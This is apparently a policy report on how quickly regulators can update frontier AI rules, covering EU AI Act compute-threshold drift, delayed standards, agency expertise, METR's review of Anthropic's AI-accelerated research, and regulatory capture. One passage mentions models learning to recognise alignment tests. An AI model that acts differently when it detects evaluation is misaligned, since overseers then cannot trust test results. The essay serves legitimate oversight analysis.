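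Pierce is right that any measure of rule lag should include the early work. But Pierce also used the EPA's ratio to suggest that most of the Interior Department's rules really took six to eight years, which does not follow. The calculation uses a base of two years after the proposal, by which time about 90 per cent of the later rules were finished. Most were finished within one year, and applying the same ratio to that gives a total of less than four years. The ratio also comes from highly technical pollution standards, so it may not apply to a rule about park signs.

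Broader studies mostly support Yackee and Yackee. Their earlier *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered all active federal rulemaking agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements did not generally cause much delay. Some seemed to speed rules up at first, though the effect weakened or reversed as a proposal aged. A 1992 study of 150 EPA rules, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), Yackee and Yackee surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies, who reported issuing many rules and doing so quickly, although officials may overstate their own speed.

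None of this shows how long important and disputed rules take. Pierce conceded in 2012 that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of such rules, and Febrizio (2022), in *Fewer Yet Larger Regulations*, still called the evidence on ossification mixed. The first safety requirements for frontier AI would almost certainly be important and disputed. A later change to one threshold might not be, if it affected few companies and followed criteria in the statute.

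The formal steps of issuing a rule could take an American AI regulator eight months at the upper end, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final rule may need another 90-day review. Drafting the rule and answering comments would take additional time. On recent trends, frontier training computation would nearly triple in eight months. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt an AI agency from the White House reviews, which would shorten the process by up to six months.

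### How American agencies revise rules

Agencies already have faster ways to make some revisions. In *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), Wagner, West and colleagues tracked 183 rules on air pollution, chemical testing, workplace safety and broadcasting after agencies had issued them. As they expected, they found more revision than scholars had assumed. Agencies had revised 73 per cent of the rules at least once and published 462 revisions in all, only about a third of which went through full notice and comment.

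Agencies could skip that procedure because American law allows exceptions for "good cause", which include changes too minor to interest the public. The EPA also used direct final rules for more than a fifth of its revisions to air pollution standards. Such a rule takes effect a few months after publication unless someone objects, in which case the agency withdraws it and goes through the normal procedure.

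The EPA's chemical testing rules, which require manufacturers to test particular chemicals in particular ways, are the closest parallel to a law that names safety tests for AI models. The EPA revised all 21 of the testing rules in the study, mostly by agreeing changes with manufacturers by letter and later publishing them as technical amendments. In 1989, for example, it published a change to how long mice had to be exposed to two chemicals and how often technicians had to take samples. An AI agency could use a similar method to replace an alignment test that models had learned to recognise.

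But many of the 462 revisions were trivial, such as correcting "of" to "or" in a table, so the count is weak evidence that agencies kept the substance of their rules current. Some apparently minor revisions did have real effects. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration turned advice into a legal requirement by changing "should" to "shall" in a rule on concrete construction, and called the change the correction of a technical error. Wagner and colleagues also found that regulated companies prompted many of the revisions, and companies have little reason to report a test that has become too easy to pass.

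Experience in finance suggests that delegation does little to speed up a first set of rules but could greatly speed up narrow revisions. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, it grows nearly thirtyfold in the 25 months that an average EU financial law takes to pass, but only about 1.7-fold in the four months between ESMA's tick-size proposal and the amended rule. Over the full 15 months for which the faulty formula applied, it would have grown more than sevenfold. An AI regulator could avoid much of that delay by watching for outdated rules and preparing revisions in advance, but a faster procedure would not help with rules it had decided to leave alone, as the Commission did with its reviews of trade reporting.

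## Speed in AI: what the EU AI Act's instruments have delivered

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It uses nearly every instrument that supporters of flexible rules recommend, including delegated acts, guidelines, a code of practice and harmonised standards, so it provides more than two years of direct evidence on how they work for AI. Some of these instruments arrived within days of when companies needed them. Most of the standards are more than a year late, and the compute threshold has not changed since negotiators set it in 2023.

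### What the Commission can change by delegated act

Article 97 of the EU AI Act lists fourteen powers to adopt delegated acts. Twelve date from 2024, and the Parliament and the Council added two in July 2026. Most of the fourteen concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

| Article | What the Commission can change |
|---|---|
| 6(6) and 6(7) | The conditions under which a system on the high-risk list escapes the high-risk duties |
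| 7(1) and 7(3) | The list of high-risk uses |
| 11(3) | The technical documentation that a high-risk system needs |
| 43(5) | The procedures for checking that a high-risk system complies |
| 43(6) | Which high-risk systems an outside body must check |
| 47(5) | The contents of a provider's declaration that its system complies |
| 51(3) | The compute threshold for systemic risk, and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it |
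| 52(4) | The criteria for deciding that a model below the threshold also poses systemic risk |
| 53(5) and 53(6) | The documentation for general-purpose models, and how providers measure items such as energy use |
| 2(13), from 2026 | Which high-risk duties to limit where product safety law already gives equal protection |
| 30(2), from 2026 | The codes that describe which kinds of AI system a testing body may assess |

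The final Act gives the Commission narrower powers than Emborg wanted. The Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight areas that legislators chose.

There is a larger gap for frontier AI. Article 55 sets safety duties for models with systemic risk. Under Article 97, the Commission can use delegated acts to change which models those duties cover, but not to add or tighten duties. The code of practice and harmonised standards have to supply the detail of the duties and keep it current.

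A delegated act also takes time after the Commission has decided what it should contain. The Commission must consult experts from the member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, as in finance, or six if either extends the period.

### The 10^25 threshold since 2023

Negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The Commission said at the time that this threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary but sets no date.

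In late July 2025, before the duties applied, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had chaired one of the groups that drafted the code of practice, also supported a revision. He wanted developers to be able to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. The Commission said it would brief member states on its plans at an AI Board meeting on 18 September.

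According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines already let a company contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk. This can help a company with a large but harmless model, but each company has to make its own case, and the process does not address dangerous models below the threshold.

The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plan to simplify digital law, and its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act left the number unchanged. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal had missed a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold, according to Euronews (2025). CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argued that thresholds based on a single quantity depart from the technology-neutral approach of the original Act, an objection that changing the number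 would not resolve.

In February 2026 an internal Commission note set out the year's plans for secondary rules under the Act. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that the threshold review was among the priorities. That review could help companies that want a higher threshold. However, the note gave low priority to the criteria for designating individual models, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Those criteria are the Act's main means of catching a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

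In April 2026, nearly seven months after the planned briefing, the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The amending law of July 2026 did not change the threshold, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a new one since. If it adopted one in December 2026, the new threshold would normally apply in March 2027 at the earliest.

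Mistakes about coverage now have more serious consequences. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Nobody knows exactly how many models exceed the threshold, because developers rarely publish their training computation. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports more than 30, a figure it attributes to Epoch AI. A month earlier, Tech Jacks Solutions had reported only 12 "notable" models, also attributing the figure to Epoch AI. The lower figure probably reflects a narrower definition, since Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 models by June 2025. The true number in December 2026 is likely well above 30, compared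 with one or two when negotiators chose the threshold.

### How far the threshold has drifted

The growing count reflects larger training runs, but better training methods cause the opposite problem. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor *e* each year, and the rule lag is *L* years, a fixed threshold drifts by

drift = e^L.

Suppose *e* is 3 and the lag is 18 months. The drift is then 3^1.5, or about 5. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start of the lag takes about 1.9 × 10^24 by the end, so a new model with that capability falls below the threshold.

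Neither *e* nor the lag is certain for the AI Act. Patel and Han's experiments imply that *e* is about 1.9, while earlier research by Epoch AI on language models suggested about 3. The lag depends on when the threshold went out of date. If that was July 2025, when governments and experts were already calling for a revision, the lag would be about 20 months, assuming the Commission adopted a new figure in December 2026 and nobody extended the objection period. The threshold has gone three years without an update since negotiators chose it in December 2023.

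| Yearly efficiency gain | Drift over 18 months | Drift over 20 months | Drift over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 27 |

At the faster rate, a developer could now match a typical 10^25 FLOP model from late 2023 with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is not far above the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission's guidelines use to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

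This drift matters more for future models than for those the Act misses now, which are not necessarily dangerous. Models like GPT-4 have been in wide use for years, and few people would now want the full systemic-risk duties to apply to every model that can match them. But if a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 and efficiency improves threefold a year, another developer could match it with less than 10^25 FLOP by early 2029. At the slower rate, this would happen in mid-2030. It could happen sooner than either date, because neither rate includes the sudden improvement in pretraining loss that Cotra and colleagues found in 2026.

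The same calculation shows why waiting makes the choice harder. Frontier training computation has grown about fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years. To keep the threshold in the same place relative to the largest training runs, the Commission would have to multiply the 2023 figure by 125. To keep covering the same capabilities, it would have to divide the figure by between 7 and 27. The two results are now roughly 900 to 3,400 times apart, and the gap grows about tenfold or more each year. A small technical adjustment in 2024 might have attracted little attention, but a new figure in 2027 will be a large political decision about what the threshold is for.

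### What arrived and when

The Commission has done better with other instruments, particularly where the Act set a date.

| Instrument | When it was due or needed | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on prohibited practices | 2 February 2025, when the prohibitions began | 4 February 2025 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Guidelines for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, when the duties began | 18 July 2025 |
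| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Implementing act on model evaluations and proceedings | 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers began | In force on 10 August 2026 |
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, later August 2025 | One in October 2026, the rest unfinished |
| Harmonised standards for general-purpose models | No date | Not yet requested in October 2026 |
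| Delegated act on the compute threshold | "When necessary" | No new figure in force |

Guidelines are the quickest of these to produce because they need no vote and create no new obligations, but they can still come too late to help much. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported the guidance for general-purpose models on the day of its release, two weeks before developers had to comply. By then, companies had known the text of the Act for a year, and the Commission could not fine them for another year.

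#### Rules for evaluations and fines

The implementing act is the best example of a binding rule that took effect nearly on time. It was at the top of the Commission's priorities in February 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) dates from 20 July and took effect three weeks later, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The Commission also had time to consult on a draft, which gave companies at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings against them, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final version gives them at least 21 days.

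The content of this act should also stay current, because the Commission specifies the technical means of access in a separate decision each time it wants to examine a model. That access may include the source code, the model's weights or everything the developer's own employees can see. If evaluators need a new kind of access in 2028, the Commission may be able to ask for it without amending the act. This approach works for a rule about the Commission's own investigations, but it would be harder to use for developers' testing duties, because developers need to know before an investigation which tests they must run.

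The Commission has also moved quickly on a companion act, which sets the procedural rules for AI Office enforcement. The amending law of July 2026 gave the Office new powers over some AI systems, and a draft of the rules was public by 12 October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes six investigative steps that would each restart the time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. In November the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group focused on AI risks, broadly supported the draft's safeguards but wanted better protection for people who give the Commission information (*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026).

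#### The code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose models was ten weeks late, a reasonable delay for a new document drafted with hundreds of participants. The Commission and the AI Board found it adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for those models began.

Updating the code is less straightforward because the Act requires the AI Office to encourage revisions "as appropriate" but sets no timetable. The code partly addresses this by requiring developers who sign it to run "state-of-the-art" evaluations, a standard that rises as methods improve, and to reassess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months.

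The Commission can also add detail without revising the code's text. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8, which concerns who is responsible for managing systemic risk inside a company. The study explains how companies should divide four kinds of responsibility, such as owning a risk and providing assurance that someone is managing it, and includes a checklist based partly on other safety-critical industries. It came out 15 months after the code, so a company that signed in 2025 spent more than a year deciding for itself what the commitment required, with the code's more general wording as a guide.

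Legislators have since made the code legally weaker but probably easier to change. The original Act let the Commission approve the code by implementing act, which would make it generally valid across the EU. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to remove that power, on the grounds that the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance, so they do not need formal approval. The AI Office can now revise the code without the Commission also having to replace an implementing act.

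#### Harmonised standards

The longest delays are in the standards. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and then the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set in a revised request. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on how AI providers should manage quality. It appeared 41 months after the request and 18 months after the first deadline.

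Standards for general-purpose models are further behind, because the Commission has not requested any. If it requested them in December 2026 and the first took as long as the first standard for high-risk systems, it would appear in May 2030. By then, the computation used to train frontier models would have grown more than two hundredfold if current growth continued. The committees might work faster the second time, since they now have some experience with AI. But standards for evaluating the most capable models depend on methods that are changing much faster than those of quality management.

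### Why the Union had to amend the Act

The Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies needed the standards well before those dates. The dates were set in the Act itself, and Article 97 gives the Commission no power to move them, so only the Parliament and the Council could do so. By contrast, EU legislators had let the Commission postpone the international rules on banks' trading risks by delegated act.

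The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the law on 29 June, and Regulation 2026/1744 is dated 8 July. (The Parliament's timeline dates the Council's approval to 29 May, which does not match the Official Journal.) The law was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have started.

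The EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons include late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and the bodies that will check compliance. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what regulators would accept, and the legislators concluded that the added costs were too high to justify keeping the original date.

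The Commission had first proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. The Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, and the Commission cannot influence when the duties start by deciding when the support is ready. But if the remaining standards are still missing in late 2027, the legislators will face the same problem again.

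Besides the problem of late detail, the Commission faced demands for a postponement from the United States, among others, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement*. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, an organisation that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews that a postponement would hurt consumers, since a biased model might deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels gained time without fixing this.

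The amending law is also evidence against the claim that legislatures are always slower than agencies. It took about eight months from proposal to publication, less than half the recent average of 17 months for EU laws that the Parliament and the Council agree at first reading. Besides changing dates, it banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission could not have added those bans by delegated act, because its powers do not extend to the list of prohibited practices. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, just over a year after the proposal and 16 months after France and Germany were pushing for a higher compute threshold.

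The comparison makes the legislators look somewhat faster than they might otherwise have been, because they had a deadline that nobody could ignore and broad support for the bans. A proposal to revise the compute threshold through primary law might easily have taken longer than eight months or become part of a larger bargain.

### Procedure and reluctance

The formal procedure explains only part of the delay in revising the threshold; for the rest of that time, the Commission had not decided to act. A revision should take about six to nine months, including consultation and drafting. A new figure adopted in December 2025, three months after the Commission was due to brief the AI Board, could have applied by June 2026, even if the Parliament or the Council had extended the objection period. It would then have been in force before the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

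The Commission may have had good reasons to leave the threshold unchanged. Raising it would release some developers from safety duties just before enforcement began, while lowering it would add companies at a time when the EU was trying to reduce regulation. Officials may also have doubted that any single number would last. Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how an adaptable rule can fit with legal predictability, and developers who had planned around 10^25 had some claim to stability. The Commission could have addressed these concerns without a delegated act by deciding to keep the present figure and publishing its review and reasons.

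With the standards, more of the delay comes from procedure and the difficulty of the work. Committees have to reach a consensus and national bodies have to vote, on subjects such as robustness and bias where experts disagree about basic methods. The Commission still had an alternative. If the standards bodies miss their deadline, Article 41 of the Act lets it write "common specifications" by implementing act, and a company that follows these is also presumed to comply. The amending law lists common specifications among the things that were late. Writing them would have required much of the expertise the committees were struggling to assemble, so the Commission might not have been faster. But by July 2026 the first deadline had passed 15 months earlier, and legislators had chosen to postpone the duties instead.

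The implementing act on evaluations faced fewer of these obstacles because it had a natural deadline, concerned the Commission's own procedures, and had to be in place before the Commission could impose fines. None of these conditions applies to the threshold. Of the fourteen powers in Article 97, only the one in Article 2(13) has a date, 2 August 2027. It requires the Commission to specify where companies can do less because other product safety laws already protect the public.

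## Expertise: whether rulemakers can know enough

A fast procedure helps little if the agency chooses the wrong number. The case for delegation depends on an agency making smaller errors than a legislature would. This has usually been a safe assumption in finance, but in frontier AI the agencies are small and new, and the companies hold much of the evidence.

### The experts in finance

ESMA employs more than 300 people and can draw on staff and data from 27 national regulators. No parliamentary committee has comparable resources for working out 114 tick sizes. The Commission usually adopts the authorities' draft standards without major changes.

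The number of drafts the Commission has sent back is a poor measure of the drafters' expertise, because the dispute has often been about policy. In 2016 the Commission returned three of ESMA's drafts under MiFID II, including one on how large a position a trader may hold in commodities. The final rules let regulators set tighter limits for some food contracts. In 2017 the Commission disagreed with the European Banking Authority over whether payment apps should have a back-up route into customers' accounts if a bank's official connection failed. The Commission wanted one and largely got its way. The authority probably knew more about payment systems, but the choice also depended on how much banks should have to do for their new competitors.

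Legislators have sometimes caught errors that experts missed. In 2016 the three European Supervisory Authorities produced a method for showing small investors how a product might perform. Members of the European Parliament objected that even the unfavourable scenario would show no loss for some products that regularly lost money. The Commission added a harsher scenario, but after the rules took effect in 2018, many forecasts were still far too optimistic because the method extrapolated from several good years. The authorities had to redesign it.

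Auditors have also found that the authorities lacked staff and access to information. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2014 that the banking authority had too few staff and too weak a mandate to ensure its 2011 stress test was reliable. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed that test in July 2011 and needed a rescue in October. In 2018 the auditors reported that the insurance authority had made limited progress in comparing the internal models insurers use to calculate how much capital they need, partly because it could not get enough information about them. The insurers therefore understood the calculations better than the authority did.

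### The AI Office and its scientific panel

The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It also helps prepare delegated and implementing acts, according to *Companion legislation*, a guide by Austria's telecoms regulator, RTR. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Office is part of a Commission department and has no legal autonomy. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), by contrast, is a separate agency.

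The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. Only some of them work on the safety of frontier models, because the staff also promote AI research and adoption. The Office also buys outside expertise, and in 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. METR also gives the Office technical assistance.

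The AI Act adds a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel advises the Office and, on request, national regulators. It can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model, which may lead to action as follows:

1. The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. If it needs more evidence, it can ask the Commission to demand information from the developer.
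2. The panel sends the alert, with its facts and reasons, to the AI Office.
3. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then demand documents or evaluate the model, and it can appoint members of the panel to help.
4. If the model is below the compute threshold, the Commission may designate it as posing systemic risk, and the developer then has the full safety duties.
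5. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission may require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses.

However, the Commission does not have to act on an alert. The panel also has to suspect a problem before it can ask for evidence, and independent experts may have little reason to suspect one in a model that a company uses only internally.

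Deckenbrunnen and colleagues see a broader weakness in how the Act is supposed to help regulators learn. Developers produce most of the evidence when they design and test their systems, and several bodies must then collect it and pass it up to the Commission. The Act does not clearly define the technical means for doing this at scale. They propose shared testing environments that would produce comparable results. These might work well for common uses of AI, where regulators can compare many systems, but only a few companies train frontier models, and they often keep their most important results secret.

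### CAISI and the FRONTIER Act's new office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main American body for testing frontier models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name and mission in 2025. Companies let it test their models under voluntary agreements. It cannot make binding rules, and in its early years it had only about $10 million a year. By July 2026, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, had left.

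No statute established CAISI (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*), so a future secretary could close or reshape it without asking Congress. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill text (House Science Committee, 2026) calls it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and gives the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish it.

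The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with Lori Trahan a month later, would instead give most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the independent verifiers, decide what counts as a substantial change to a model, and receive confidential reports of incidents and catastrophic risks. The Under Secretary would also advise the Secretary on emergency orders to suspend a model.

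Critics object that the bill barely creates the office that would do this work. As introduced, the bill established the post in one line of its definitions section. It authorised no money for the office, gave it no special power to hire technical staff and allowed it to charge only limited fees. The Secretary would appoint the official without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need.

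An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had given these responsibilities mainly to CAISI's director. It would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, which stops at about $200,000. Leading AI companies pay their researchers several times that. The FRONTIER Act as introduced did not mention CAISI, so even if Congress passed both bills, the government's experienced testers might not help write the rules.

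The Secretary could lend CAISI's staff to the new office, and Congress could fund the office in a separate law. But the office would have to find a leader, recruit specialists and write several sets of regulations at once, within a few months. If it couldn't attract enough experts, it would probably copy much of the regulations' detail from the companies' existing practices.

Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November 2026 and promised the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The summary alone cannot settle the criticism, because the bill itself would have to establish the office, authorise money for it and either let it hire at competitive pay or give it CAISI's staff.

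### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best recent evidence of how much more a company can know than the public. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI makes the next models arrive sooner, fixed safety requirements will also go out of date sooner.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. The internal data included training computation, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models.

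METR concluded that, on tasks with clear criteria for success, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
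| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing better training methods could make the problem worse, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

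Anthropic's public statements gave a less complete picture. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

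The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the factor-of-two threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. A regulator could hardly have checked this claim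 without the company's forecasts.

Even specialists outside the company had underestimated the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts of fully automated AI research to earlier dates after reading METR's findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone looking only at released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed. The scores of internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

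### Setting a threshold without the evidence

A regulator revising a compute threshold needs to know how quickly training methods are improving, which is among the information Anthropic redacted. Capability depends roughly on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If overall progress doubles in speed while computation grows at its old rate, efficiency must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Cotra estimates that it is improving two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes.

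Suppose efficiency used to improve threefold a year. At twice that pace it improves ninefold a year, and at three times the pace, 27-fold. The Commission would need up to about nine months to revise the AI Act's threshold. In that time, the computation needed for a given capability would fall as follows:

| Pace of efficiency gains | Yearly gain | Fall over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 3 times | 2.3 times |
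| Twice as fast | 9 times | 5.2 times |
| Three times as fast | 27 times | 12 times |

If the Commission assumed the old rate but the fastest one was correct, its new threshold would be about five times too high on the day it applied. This is only an illustration, since one company's gains may not spread quickly to others. But it suggests that even a regulator with excellent staff could badly misjudge a threshold by relying on public data.

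METR's access also depended on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computation between safety and capabilities research partway through. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The Commission is better placed because it can demand information by law. Mowshowitz suggests Congress should subpoena what Anthropic knows.

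METR spent roughly half a person-year on the assessment, so an agency that repeated it twice a year at five developers would need only about five full-time staff. Recruiting people who can do this work is harder. Anthropic offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined.

### The case for disclosure first

Many specialists think the science of AI evaluation is still too unsettled to write into binding rules. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. METR had full access to an unusually large body of evidence, but much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine the evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, the framing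 of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. If an agency had made such surveys compulsory in 2025, every developer might now be producing the same weak evidence.

This is a strong argument against prescribing particular tests or pass marks, but a weaker one against requiring disclosure. A regulator can ask for the computation used in each stage of training, internal benchmark scores and the company's own forecasts before anyone knows how best to weigh them. It can restrict the most sensitive figures to auditors or a few officials. It could later require particular tests or safeguards once evidence showed that they worked.

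Finance offers a precedent for regulators using poor early data to learn what to fix. After the 2008 crisis, the EU required both sides of a derivatives contract to report it, starting in 2014. For years the two reports often didn't match. Regulators tightened the format more than once, and since April 2024 firms have had to report up to 203 items instead of 129.

But that took ten years, and a dangerous AI capability could appear much sooner. Disclosure also protects people only if officials can interpret the information and have the power to act on it. While the science is unsettled, a legislature could pair disclosure with a general duty to keep catastrophic risk low and a power to stop a dangerous model. The agency could then respond to what a company disclosed without first finishing a detailed testing rule.

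## Capture: who shapes the detail

An agency that depends on developers for evidence will meet them often, and its rules may gradually shift towards what they want. Critics of delegation call this capture, but many of them have little evidence for it beyond who attended the meetings.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard. In their definition, an industry captures regulation when its own deliberate efforts repeatedly turn the rules away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Suppose the Commission raised the AI Act's compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP after developers had lobbied for it. Anyone who alleged capture would have to:

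1. state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could refute (for example, that models between the two figures can give terrorists serious help);
2. show that the change moved the rule away from that interest and towards the developers';
3. show that developers sought the change, and that their efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

Heavy participation by industry helps only with the third test. An industry's gain from a rule also proves little, since almost every rule benefits somebody and the gain may be an accident or a side effect. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission. He expected the commission to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that one railway lawyer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted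 it ever since as proof that capture occurred.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the rule still does more good than having no rule, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing the rule or starting again. Weak capture is therefore a reason to repair an agency rather than close it. In the same book's conclusion, they report that recent research has found far more nuance than the old picture of powerful firms always getting their way.

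The first test is the hardest, because people disagree about the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the aims of statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This works fairly well for judging an agency's rules, but it cannot detect lobbying that weakened the statute itself.

Technical detail is more exposed to capture than broad principles. A company that would save $10 million a year under a looser testing rule can pay several people to follow every draft. Each member of the public has very little at stake in that rule and would need weeks to understand it. The company also knows what the test costs and how well it works, so officials have good reasons to consult it.

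### The evidence from finance

European financial regulators have long heard more from the industry than from anyone else. In 2014 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and two Austrian labour organisations found that the industry dominated 15 of the 17 EU expert groups on finance that they examined. Stefano Pagliari and Kevin Young compared responses to consultations in several fields and found that respondents were less varied in finance than in the others. EU law now gives financial firms 13 of the 30 seats on ESMA's stakeholder group. Consumers, employees and other users have another 13, and academics have four. Seats may not be enough, though, because this group found tick sizes too technical to advise on.

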